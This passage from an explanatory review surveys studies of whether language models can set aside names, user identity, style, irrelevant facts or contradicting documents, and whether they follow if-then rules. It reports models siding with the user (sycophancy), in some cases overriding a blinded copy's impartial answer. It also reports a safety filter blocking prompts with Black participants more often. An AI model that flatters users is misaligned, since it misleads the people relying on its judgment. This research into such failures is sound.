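However, redaction was certain to work in this experiment, because the male and female versions of each CV differed only in the name. Any score difference left after redaction was noise. Identical prompts received different scores 17% of the time, even at a setting meant to remove randomness. The experiment shows that the models responded to the names and that one reasonable instruction failed to stop them, but removing names may not be enough for real applicants, whose CVs differ in other ways.

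### Taking the user's side

A model may also have to ignore who is asking. Models tend to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. A person who wants an honest opinion on a quarrel might try to prevent this by writing "ignore the fact that one of these people is me".

Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes about matters such as shared housework, overhanging trees and inheritances. Each prompt contained both parties' accounts in full, one labelled as the user's side and the other as "their side", and the model had to answer "You" or "Them". The researchers swapped the labels and the order of the accounts, which gave 240 prompts. They then calculated how much the labels mattered:

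user bias = support for party A when A is the user − support for party A when B is the user

Support is the logit of the answer that favours A minus the logit of the other answer. A model whose answers depended only on the accounts would score zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 16.1 logits, and in all 60 disputes it favoured a position more when it belonged to the user. GPT-4.1 scored 9.3 on average, but its answers leaned against the user in a minority of disputes.

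Instructions barely reduced Qwen's bias, which stayed above 11 logits under all of them. With GPT-4.1 the result depended on the wording. It still favoured the user by 2.5 to 6.6 logits when told to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. When told not to be "sycophantic or biased in my favor", it favoured the other party by 5.9 logits. A user who gave that last instruction to get an impartial answer would have got one biased against them, and would probably have trusted it more because it was unwelcome.

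These figures may overstate how much the models favoured the user's interests. "You" always meant the user and "Them" always meant the other party, so a habit of writing "You" would count as favouritism. Likewise, the instruction against favouring the user may have made the models more likely to answer "Them" without changing how they assessed the dispute. A prompt that named the parties by letter, and mentioned that the user was Person D, could distinguish a bias towards the word from a bias towards the user, although the user gets skewed advice in either case.

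### Asking a blinded copy

Unlike a person, a language model can query a copy of itself that hasn't been given a particular fact. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sent a prompt written by the model to a fresh copy of itself and returned the copy's answer. If the model left race and gender out of that prompt, the copy's answer couldn't depend on them.

The models didn't use this tool reliably. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called the copy in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never called it. Their redactions were also imperfect. With the "ignore" instruction, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to the copy, but it left in gendered pronouns in a third of its calls, and Qwen did so in 78%. Sometimes a model described the case but left out the question.

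The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which they supplied a correctly redacted call and the copy's answer, and measured what the model told the user. Both models overwhelmingly gave the copy's answer. Their answers were closer to the blind baseline than when they had no instruction, and the differences between groups were no longer significant. No other method in the study achieved both results.

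This is another way of redacting the application, and the bank employee could get the same benefit by sending the redacted version and ignoring the first model. The tool would be more useful in a long conversation where nobody has prepared a redacted version and the model has to decide what to leave out. The tests suggest that the model needs better instructions or training to make that decision. Each consultation also adds cost and delay.

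In the disputes, the blinded copy was given labels for the parties, such as Person D and Person Q. Its answers greatly reduced the bias towards the user but did not eliminate it, because the models followed them more often when they favoured the user. GPT-4.1 followed 83% of the answers that favoured the user and 76% of those that favoured the other party. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. The difference was significant under most, but not all, of the instructions.

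Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly" sycophantic. They reason that a model without an unbiased answer may favour the user by accident, but a model that has been given one and departs from it does so knowingly. The evidence doesn't require this conclusion. To follow the copy, the model had to work out whether "D" was the user and then translate the letter into "You" or "Them". Mistakes at that step, together with a habit of writing "You", could produce the same pattern without any intention. The overrides do show that a model given the right answer doesn't always pass it on. They are also easy to detect, because the record shows that the copy chose one party and the model chose the other, whereas an ordinary prompt leaves no such record.

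### What redaction misses

Removing the name from a CV leaves other clues to a person's background. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs advertised in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. This produced 4,000 versions without changing the qualifications. The models they tested could identify the candidate's ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone, but needed the activities and hobbies to identify gender.

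The clues also affected outcomes. Across 18 models, CVs with details typical of Chinese men generally ranked highest, and CVs with details typical of Indian or Malay women tended to rank near the bottom. When models compared each CV with a version that lacked the personal details, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Asking for a short explanation before the verdict didn't reliably narrow this gap, and the average rose slightly to 7.2 points.

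The researchers chose stereotypical details, so a candidate's group may be harder to infer from a real CV. Some details could also be relevant to a job, as membership of a robotics club might be for an engineer. But job relevance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the groups ranked similarly across male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. Karvonen and Marks found a similar pattern when they removed names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

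A stricter redactor could also delete languages, colleges and hobbies, but each deletion risks removing information relevant to the decision. Even personal attributes are sometimes relevant. The right dose of a medicine, for example, may depend on the asker's age.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tried to automate this distinction. Their system finds statements about the user's identity, asks a model whether removing each one would change the information needed for an answer, and deletes only those that wouldn't. A model then answers the edited question. The researchers compared this with an instruction not to use the user's identity, measuring how far performance for each of 18 identities, such as "teenager" or "Hindu", strayed from the average:

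identity effect = average of | score for one identity − average score for all identities |

With Llama 3.3 70B on questions about common misconceptions, the effect was 0.89 percentage points without any safeguard, 0.73 with the instruction and 0.15 with selective deletion. The instruction worked best with gpt-oss-20B on a test of general knowledge, where it cut the effect from 4.5 points to 0.6. But with the same model on harmful requests, it raised the effect from 0.8 to 1.4, so refusals depended more on who was asking. Selective deletion did better than the instruction for all three models on all four tests. But it still relies on a model to judge relevance, and an error could delete a fact that the user needed the model to consider.

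### Losing the evidence along with the attribute

A model can also avoid using someone's race by disregarding what that person says. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, found this in several current models. Their experiment uses two urns, one with mostly red chips and one with mostly blue, and the model must judge which urn the chips come from. It sees one chip, and then another participant reports the colour of a second. The report is true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and has to estimate how reliable the participant is. An estimate of 1 means the report is as good as seeing the chip, and 0.5 means it is no more informative than a coin toss.

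The researchers changed only the description of the participant, for example from "a Black male professor" to "a white elementary school girl". GPT-5.6 luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models they tested, gave an estimate of exactly 0.5 for 46% of Black participants and 9% of white ones when set to reason at length. Estimates between 0.5 and 0.6 were almost absent, which suggests that the model was making a separate decision to discard the report and not just expressing strong distrust. When it did assess participants, it trusted the Black ones slightly more, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. The two decisions combine as follows:

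overall reliability = (share assessed × average estimate when assessed) + (share discarded × 0.5)

This gives 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69 for Black participants and 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78 for white participants. Auditors who left out the discarded reports would conclude that the model favoured Black participants, although it gave their evidence less weight overall.

The pattern varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report and trusted Black participants slightly more than white participants. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded about three-quarters of reports from both groups. GPT-5.6 terra, the larger OpenAI model, discarded white participants' reports somewhat more often. With Claude Fable 5.1, a safety filter blocked 66% of prompts with a Black participant and 41% of those with a white one before the model could answer.

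Arnold and colleagues then told the model to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the participant like any other, apparently testing this only on GPT-5.6 luna at its lower reasoning setting. With the instruction, the model discarded between 63% and 93% of each group's reports, up from 31% overall without it. The model treated the groups more alike only because it discarded most reports from all of them. The instruction should have brought the described participants into line with the undescribed ones, but the model also discarded more reports from the undescribed participants, who had no description to ignore, so the wording of the instruction must have caused much of the change.

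Feedback worked better than instructions. The researchers ran twelve rounds with the same participant, scored the model on its estimates, and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white participants with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five model settings. Scoring without revealing the truth backfired with luna, which discarded almost every report. A bank rarely learns so quickly whether its model was right, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

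### Graders told to ignore style

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and tell the grader to judge the content and ignore length, layout or the order of the answers. These instructions are easier to test than "ignore gender", because researchers can choose questions with known answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that style influenced five graders far more than order did. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, while Claude preferred shorter ones, so a warning against long answers could strengthen some graders' bias toward short ones.

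In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) warned three graders about a particular bias before having them compare two answers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices without and with the warning. For order bias, it instead shows how often the grader made the same choice when the answers were swapped.

| Bias named in the warning | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
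|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | 79 → 91 | 71 → 83 | 51 → 75 |
| Length | 94 → 95 | 95 → 94 | 76 → 75 |
| Order | 87 → 86 | 80 → 84 | 84 → 86 |
| Formatting | 97.6 → 96.8 | 95.2 → 94.6 | 91.2 → 90.8 |

The warning helped a lot with fake citations but little with length or formatting. Asking the grader to review its first verdict for bias worked better than the warning on length, raising Gemma's accuracy to 92%, but worse on citations. Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 pairs wrong, because of citations or for other reasons. The warning corrected 62 of them and the review corrected 28. In its review, the model often identified the citation as fake and the claim as false but still labelled its verdict unbiased.

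The gains on citations need some caution because, in that test, the wrong answer always had the fake citations and the right answer never did. A grader that penalised citations would have scored 100%, so the test can't show whether a model ignored the citations or counted them against the answer.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, looked for such side effects in GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. When two answers had the same content but only one displayed its sources, GPT-5.5 preferred the one with sources 86% of the time. They then tried increasingly strict instructions. In one set of pairs, the answer with sources was slightly vaguer than the plain one, and human readers mostly saw no clear winner. Without an instruction, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with sources half the time. When the prompt told the models to judge quality and ignore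 citations, all three rated at least 96% of these pairs as ties.

The stricter instructions caused problems when the plain answer was better. In these pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with sources left out a step of the reasoning. On financial pairs of this kind, all three models picked the better answer at least 88% of the time under the milder instructions, including the one to judge quality and ignore citations. DeepSeek's rate fell to 46% under a stricter instruction that put correctness first. Under the strictest instruction, which required ties, the models called between 91% and 100% of pairs equal, so they no longer rewarded either citations or better reasoning.

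The models may have been following the instruction when they declared some of those ties. If a user asks a model to judge correctness and both answers are correct, a tie is reasonable, and the problem is that the instruction excluded more than the user intended. The milder instruction, which named both the feature to ignore and what to judge instead, produced one of the better results for any request to ignore a feature, and that result came from recent models.

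Removing the source display before grading worked even when the strict instructions failed. Zhao and colleagues had a model rewrite each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and any missing support, and compared the records. On the financial questions, the graders picked the better answer at least 98% of the time. This cost more than five times as much as a single comparison. The model also did part of the grading when it rewrote the answers, because noting a missing step already identifies the weaker answer.

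## Can a model set aside irrelevant text, or a document it was given?

The instructions in the previous section specified what to ignore, such as gender or the length of an answer. Someone who pastes a long email thread into a prompt often can't be that specific, because sorting what matters from what doesn't is part of what they want the model to do. If they write "Ignore anything irrelevant", the model has to recognise which facts don't matter and also keep them out of its answer. School maths problems are a convenient way to test this, because each has one right answer and adding an irrelevant fact doesn't change it.

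### One irrelevant sentence

If a bar of soap costs Maria $8 and lasts her two months, she will spend $48 on soap in a year. The answer is the same if the problem also says that her neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, gave this longer problem to an OpenAI model of the time that could solve the original version. It answered $96, $960 or $192, depending on how the prompt asked it to set out its working. It reached $960 by first treating the neighbour's ten months as the time Maria's soap lasts.

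The researchers built their test, GSM-IC, from 100 problems in a well-known collection of school maths problems, choosing only ones that the model could solve with at least one style of prompt. They wrote templates for irrelevant sentences and varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected to a person in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the problem's other numbers. They checked by hand that no sentence changed the answer. This gave 58,052 altered problems, and they used 4,000 of them.

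They then put two sentences at the start of the prompt. One was an instruction to solve school maths problems, and the other was "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The table shows the percentage of problems that the model code-davinci-002 solved. In the last column, an original problem counts as solved only if the model got every altered version right.

| How the prompt asked for the working | Original problems | Irrelevant sentence added | Sentence added, told to ignore | Every version right, without → with the instruction |
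|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, after a worked example | 95 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 6 → 15 |
| Split into smaller questions, after a worked example | 94 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 18 → 25 |
| As a computer program, after a worked example | 83 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 5 → 6 |
| Step by step, no example | 44 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 1 → 1 |

The instruction helped in every row, but it recovered at most about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Even with the best combination of prompt and instruction, three-quarters of the original problems had at least one irrelevant sentence that could make the model answer wrongly (last column).

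The gain seems to come from the request to ignore. Telling the model to solve school maths problems made no significant difference by itself, which rules out the explanation that any introduction to the task would have helped. The request to ignore also did little harm on ordinary problems, where a model that ignored too much would have lost facts it needed. However, "feel free to" only gives permission, and the researchers did not test a firmer version.

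Running the step-by-step prompt 20 times and taking the most common answer worked better than the instruction, raising accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%. The right answer appeared at least once among the 20 attempts for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the irrelevant sentence rarely put a problem beyond the model's ability. Replacing the worked example with one that contained an irrelevant fact raised accuracy to 76.8%, about as much as the instruction did. With the original step-by-step prompt, the model solved 81% of problems when the irrelevant sentence was off-topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, but 63% when it was on the same topic as the problem.

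### More distractors and longer reasoning

These results come from models that are several generations old, and a single extra sentence is a mild test. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, GSM-DC, in which they could set the number of irrelevant facts and the number of reasoning steps separately. A program generates a network of quantities, each calculated from others, and picks out the chain that leads to the answer. It then adds quantities that aren't on the chain and turns the whole network into sentences. In one of the simplest problems, an arts campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, a science park has one more Zion Market than the campus has T&T supermarkets, and the model has to work out how many Zion Markets the science park has. The distractors are similar sentences about other shops and campuses.

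The researchers tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to 15 distractors. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. On five-step problems, the accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Accuracy fell less steeply on problems with fewer steps.

They describe the pattern with a formula:

error rate ∝ (number of distractors)^δ

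The larger δ is, the faster errors grow as distractors accumulate. For Grok-3-Beta, the estimated δ is 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. The formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its exact shape, because an exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by almost four between one distractor and 15, while Grok's error rate rose from 57% to 81%.

The absolute scores also need careful interpretation, because all the arithmetic is modulo 5 (so 3 + 2 equals 0) and the models had to follow a fixed format for their working. That probably explains why GPT-4.1 scored only 26% with a single distractor. The models' final answers held up better than their working. More importantly, the prompt contained no instruction to ignore anything, so GSM-DC measures how easily irrelevant facts distract a model without a warning, not whether it obeys an instruction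 to ignore them.

Training on problems with distractors made a very small model much better at ignoring them. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. After training on problems without distractors, it solved 82% of new problems of the same kind but only 36% when they contained distractors. After training on problems with many distractors, it still solved 82% of the problems without distractors, and it solved 78% of those with them. The benefit faded on problems longer than any in the training set, where accuracy with distractors was 19%. It rose to 24% when a second model scored each partial solution and the search continued only from the most promising ones.

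The distractors also caused arithmetic mistakes, even when the model didn't use them in its calculation. The model trained on clean problems chose the right quantities in 41% of the problems with distractors, but it both chose the right quantities and calculated correctly in only 36%. For a model trained with distractors, the two figures were 75% and 73%.

Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) tested whether this helps them ignore irrelevant facts, using 3,685 altered maths problems in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. The irrelevant facts are closely tied to each problem's story. Some give the number of similar objects that another person has, and others describe a purchase that someone planned but never made. Accuracy fell by up to 41 percentage points for ordinary models with 3 to 12 billion parameters,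 and by 14 to 20 points for two reasoning models from the Qwen3 family. One of these, Qwen3-8B, wrote nearly twice as much on the altered problems as on the originals and still got many of the altered ones wrong.

Al Nazi and colleagues told a language model to list every quantity in a problem, label each one as relevant or as a distractor, and specify the calculation. A program then worked out the answer from the relevant quantities alone. Without training, this method raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B on the altered problems from 49% to 61% in one of the two collections but lowered it from 54% to 48% in the other. After training on the new format, the model scored 67% and 64%. It wrote about a ninth as much as Qwen3-8B for similar overall accuracy. The training problems contained few distractors, and none that the researchers had added, so making the model label each quantity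 may itself be useful. The researchers did not compare prompts with and without a plain request to ignore irrelevant facts.

The text people give to models is usually longer than a maths problem. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added thousands of words of useless text to questions from 11 existing tests of maths, science, document search, social bias and simulated customer service. The added text was random documents, old conversations on other subjects, or passages that looked relevant but did not help. The researchers removed questions where the added text changed or gave away the answer.

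All seven reasoning models did worse with added text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models in 2025, had an ordinary average of 80 across its 11 scores without added text, 74 with random documents, 67 with old conversations and 57 with passages that looked relevant. The paper reports a drop of up to 80% for the weakest model, but that figure depends heavily on the harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down. The weakest model's score on customer service for a shop fell from 10.2 to 0.8, while the ordinary average of its 11 scores fell by 45%.

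The added text also lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on BBQ, a test of whether models fall back on social stereotypes. The score fell from 93 to 34 when the added passage resembled the question, but only to 87 when the documents were random. A prompt that passes a bias test on its own may therefore work differently in a long conversation, as the hiring prompts in the previous section did once they included details about the employer.

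As the added text became more similar to the question, the models wrote longer reasoning, but their accuracy still fell. In a separate experiment with simple arithmetic, a small Qwen model placed more weight on the distracting words when it got the answer wrong than when it got it right. This correlation does not show that the extra weight caused the errors, since a model might also place weight on a passage in order to reject it.

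Lee and colleagues also tried several remedies on three open models. One was a prompt format designed to help a model find useful passages in a large body of text and reason from them. With relevant-looking distractors, it barely raised the ordinary average for Qwen3-4B, from 34 to 36. Because the format was designed for finding passages, this result is weak evidence about a direct instruction to ignore the rest. Training the model to imitate good answers lowered the average to 25. Rewarding it for correct answers raised the average to 41, and an additional reward for identifying the helpful information before answering raised it to 43. The additional reward can distinguish a model that lacked the knowledge from one that followed the wrong passage, which a reward for the final answer can't.

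Of these tests, only GSM-IC isolates the effect of a plain instruction to ignore irrelevant facts, and it used models from 2022. Later experiments showed that much stronger models were still distracted. How much a warning would help those models is still unknown, although the methods that worked best all made the model practise selecting facts or mark its selection explicitly.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

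A false document can mislead a model, as an irrelevant fact can, but it can also contain a complete wrong answer. In the example from the first section, a model told to ignore the false sentence "The capital of France is London" should answer Paris, as it would if the sentence weren't there. The user could usually delete that sentence, but someone who asks for criticisms of a newspaper article has to leave the article in the prompt.

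In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested whether models can follow such an instruction. For each model, they collected factual questions that it answered the same way regardless of phrasing, while rejecting the alternative answer. They paired each question with three passages: one that agreed with the model's answer, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. For example, a model might answer that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. In the plausible passage, Mars's gravity made the grooves, and in the absurd one, a witch's dance party with tiny aliens did.

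In one version of the task, the models were told to answer from memory and ignore the passage. GPT-5.2, the most capable of the six models, gave its original answer 89% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 72% with the absurd passage, and 34% with the plausible one. A model that followed the instruction would have scored about the same in all three cases. Sun and colleagues also varied how strongly they worded the instruction. This changed the overall scores, but the passages that contradicted the model's answer still lowered them.

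The task was to answer without the passage, so a model that is persuaded by it has failed. The failure is partly excusable, because the questions came from collections in which more than one answer has real support, and a plausible passage may offer a good reason to change one's mind. A person who had just read it would also struggle to report what they had thought beforehand. The result also means that users will find it hardest to get a model to disregard a document when the document is convincing, which is when they are least likely to notice its influence.

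Answers that should have come from the passage also drew on the model's memory. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with the absurd passage than with the one that agreed with its memory. This matters to a company whose documents contain newer information than the model's training data, although few company documents are as strange as the passage about the alien dance party. The conflict had little effect when the task was only to copy out the sentence that answered the question. Someone who wants to know what a document says may therefore do better to ask for the relevant sentence than for an answer based on the document.

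Sun and colleagues found that repeating the passage, or asking the model to give its reasons, made it rely more on the passage. This improved results when the model was supposed to answer from the passage and worsened them when it was supposed to answer from memory. A company that adds either step to every prompt would therefore help the model use its documents but make it worse at ignoring them when told to.

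### Why studies disagree about which source wins

Earlier studies found conflicting results on what models do when a document contradicts their learned answer and nobody tells them which to prefer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time in a 2021 study but accepted the document's answer about 96% of the time in a 2024 study. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the documents. The 2021 study swapped one name for another, so the rest of the passage still described the original person or place. The 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

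His own experiment used 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, each paired with one sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer. When the sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the wrong answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. The models were less likely to accept it if they had already answered the question themselves and then received the same sentence as a "new source", with rates of 85% and 84%.

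The models also accepted false sentences less often when the facts were well known. In the version where the model had already answered, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false sentence 85% of the time for the least-viewed third of Wikipedia subjects and 54% for the most-viewed third. In all five models, the odds of accepting the false sentence fell by 31% to 40% each time page views rose by a factor of about 2.7. Page views are only a stand-in for how often a fact appeared in training, but the pattern suggests that an instruction to use memory will work best where the model's memory is strong.

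In a smaller test, Jeripity Venkata told the models which source to use. When told to answer only from the document, they gave its false answer almost every time. When told to "use your own knowledge", they still gave that answer in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

The 71% figure probably overstates disobedience. "Use your own knowledge" doesn't rule out using the sentence too, so a cooperative reader might use both. Some of the films are also so obscure that a model may never have learned who directed them, leaving it only the document to go on. Sun and colleagues avoided both problems by instructing the models to use memory alone and choosing questions the models could already answer. Their results for GPT-5.2 are therefore better evidence that a recent model can fail to set a document aside, at least when the document is plausible.

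### Finding the switch inside the model

A model that answers "London" after being told to ignore the context may have failed in one of two ways. The false sentence may have prevented the model from recalling Paris, or the model may have had both answers available and chosen the wrong one because the instruction did not affect the choice. These failures need different remedies, and the model's behaviour alone doesn't show which one occurred. Minder and colleagues looked for where this choice is made inside three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

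The researchers first needed models that followed the instructions reliably. The main training set paired questions about Wikipedia facts with paragraphs that another model had written to support a false answer. One such paragraph describes a Finnish artist's love of Tunisia and explains how he became a citizen there. After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, the three models answered correctly under both instructions for 85% to 95% of items, a measure called pair accuracy. Without fine-tuning, the ordinary chat version of Llama did much worse. Putting ten worked examples in the prompt raised its pair accuracy to about 88%, almost as high as fine-tuning did.

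The skill transferred only partly to other tasks. Accuracy was lower on questions that required an extra step. For example, one text said that Tunis is in the same country as London and that London is in France, and the model had to work out which country Tunis is in. Accuracy fell much further on arithmetic questions where the context redefined part of a sum. The researchers also replaced the worded instruction with a number, "Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1". Llama models trained on the numbers could also follow the worded instruction, but those trained on the worded instruction had trouble with the numbers.

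Minder and colleagues looked for where the fine-tuned Llama model processed the instruction by using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the same text and question once with "ignore the context" and once with "only listen to the context". Then they copied activations from the first run into the second and checked whether the answer changed from London to Paris. They copied only the output of the attention components, which bring information from earlier words to the current position, and only at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

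Testing every possible combination of layers would take far too long, because the number of combinations doubles with each layer. The researchers instead worked through the model in order:

1. They copied the first layer, then the first two, and so on, until the answer from the other run became highly probable somewhere in the model.
2. They dropped layers from the beginning of that range for as long as the effect survived.
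3. If later layers suppressed the new answer, they added those layers to the set one at a time.

For Llama, copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. To test whether those layers supplied the answer itself, London or Paris, the researchers had the model translate its intermediate activations into words. After they switched a run from memory to context, the context answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. They concluded that layers 12 to 16 carry the choice of source and that later layers retrieve the corresponding answer. The memory and context answers came through partly different layers, and layer 24 was important for both.

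Minder and colleagues next investigated how the model represents the choice. The activations at one position in one layer are a list of several thousand numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The researchers guessed that a single direction in this space, u, encodes the choice. To find it, they trained a program that took a run with one instruction and replaced only the part of its activations along u with the corresponding part from a run with the opposite instruction. The program searched for a direction where this replacement would change the answer. They looked for this direction in layer 16, the last of the layers that carry the choice.

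Once they had the direction, they could dispense with the second run and set the value by hand:

new activations = old activations − (u · old activations) u + c u

The middle term removes whatever the activations already contain along u, and the last term adds a chosen amount, c. For Llama, c was 6 for "use the context" and −6 for "use memory". The prompt no longer included the instruction, only the false sentence about France and the question. The model should answer London when c is 6 and Paris when c is −6.

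The fine-tuned model had a pair accuracy of 83% with the hand-set value and no instruction, compared with 95% when it received the instruction in words. The same direction also worked in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had not been trained on the task. Its pair accuracy reached 73%, well above what it achieved when told in words which source to use.

The method did not work in every case. The base version of Llama, which has no instruction tuning, scored 0% when given only the text and the question. With ten worked examples in the prompt, however, the hand-set value worked better in this version than in the fine-tuned chat model. It was relatively ineffective in a base model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the task, perhaps because this training had moved the weights furthest from those of the model where they found the direction. They also found comparable directions in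 Mistral and Gemma, and these transferred to versions of those models without the special training.

### What the switch reveals about instructions in words

Setting c by hand often let the ordinary chat model produce both answers, so the false sentence had not erased its access to Paris in those cases. Many of the model's failures must therefore have come from choosing the wrong source, and the instruction "ignore the context" did not reliably make it choose the right one.

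Minder and colleagues also found that the two instructions pushed a model's activations further apart along u in versions of the model that followed them better. The correlation between this distance and pair accuracy was 0.91 across versions of Llama and above 0.87 for the other two families. In versions that followed the instructions badly, the two values along u were nearly the same. Training and worked examples may therefore improve obedience partly by teaching the model to connect the words to a switch it already has.

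The correlation doesn't prove that the instruction works only through this direction. The experiments that set the value by hand left out the instruction, so they show that the direction can control the choice, but not that it accounts for the instruction's whole effect. The gap between 83% and 95% in the fine-tuned model suggests that the instruction also has effects that a single number in one layer doesn't capture.

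The switch is also narrow. It selects between two complete answers, one from the text and one from memory, and works best when the context states the answer explicitly, so the model can copy it. Many real requests require a mixture of the two. A good criticism of an article, for example, draws on both the text and memory. Minder and colleagues leave such mixtures to future work, along with the question of whether the direction affects other kinds of instruction-following. Their experiments provide no evidence that moving along u would help a model ignore an applicant's gender or a stray sentence about shampoo, where the unwanted and useful information are both in the context.

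All three models are small and date from 2024. Customers of commercial models can't set the value by hand and can only give the model written instructions. GPT-5.2's results with plausible passages indicate that such instructions could still fail in a much larger model at the end of 2025. For a question that doesn't depend on the document, starting a new conversation without it is the safer way to get an answer from the model's memory.

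## Do models carry out if-then rules reliably?

A shop might have a model sort its incoming messages with one rule: "if the message mentions a refund, route it to billing; otherwise route it to support." The model has to test the condition, pick the branch that goes with the result and carry it out. It can fail in at least four ways:

- It misjudges the condition, for example by not recognising "I'd like my money back" as a request for a refund.
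- It judges the condition correctly but chooses the wrong branch, so a message that it recognised as a refund request goes to support.
- It acts on the rule when the condition doesn't hold, and sends a question about opening hours to billing.
- It drops the rule late in a conversation, after following it for the first twenty messages.

If a model sends a refund request to support instead of billing, it may have misjudged the condition, taken the wrong branch or forgotten the rule. These errors need different fixes, since a clearer definition of a refund request won't help a model that has stopped applying the rule. The rule itself may also be badly written. If it sends every message that mentions a refund to billing, a model that follows it will send "I don't want a refund, just a replacement" there too, which is probably not what the shop wanted.

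### What 95% accuracy can hide

Suppose the shop tests three models on 100 messages, 10 of which are about refunds. The numbers below are invented.

| | Refund messages sent to billing | Other messages sent to support | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 95% | 75% |
| Model B | 10 of 10 | 85 of 90 | 95% | 97% |
| Model C | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 50% |

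Models A and B have the same overall accuracy, but model A misses half the refunds. Model C sends everything to support and still gets 90% right, because most messages belong there. Balanced accuracy, here the average of the two shares in the table, shows the difference because it gives both kinds of message equal weight.

Even this number doesn't show everything the shop may care about. Model B makes few mistakes, but a third of the messages it sends to billing (5 of 15) don't belong there. It is therefore better to report the two shares separately. A low share of refund messages sent to billing means the model misses cases, and a low share of other messages sent to support means it raises false alarms.

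### Choosing a branch and carrying it out

In *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave models rules to obey in 14 simple text scenarios and used a program to check whether each conversation broke any of them. Almost all models at the time struggled to follow the rules, even in straightforward cases.

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested instructions with branches. In one, the model must describe a painting in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The instruction writers had made the first of two branches correct about 70% of the time, so a model could have scored well by always taking it. The researchers added versions with other paintings or inputs so that each branch was correct equally often.

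GPT-4 met 88% of the requirements in instructions that only listed requirements, 82% in those with a single choice, and 69% in those with three or more levels of structure, such as a choice within a choice. Choosing the wrong branch counted as failing every requirement inside it. Wen and colleagues also grouped versions of an instruction that differed only in the input, such as the Mona Lisa and a picture of a galloping horse, and gave credit only if the model met every requirement in every version. On instructions with nested choices, GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the groups. This test is strict, because a reply that picks the right branch but breaks another requirement fails the whole group.

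Breaking the instructions into separate steps didn't help. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick a branch in one turn and carry it out in a later one, its score fell from 66% to 63% for single choices and from 48% to 41% for the most deeply nested ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that mistakes in early turns carried over into later ones.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Instruction Following*, tried to separate errors in choosing a rule from errors in carrying it out. They gave models a question and three if-then rules, only one of which applied, and told them to choose a rule before reasoning from it. They counted a triggering error if the model chose a rule that didn't apply, and an execution error if it chose the right rule but drew the wrong conclusion. Triggering errors were common when the condition was complicated, such as a long chain of family relationships in a puzzle. Execution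 errors were common when the condition was easy to recognise but the rule's conclusion was strange.

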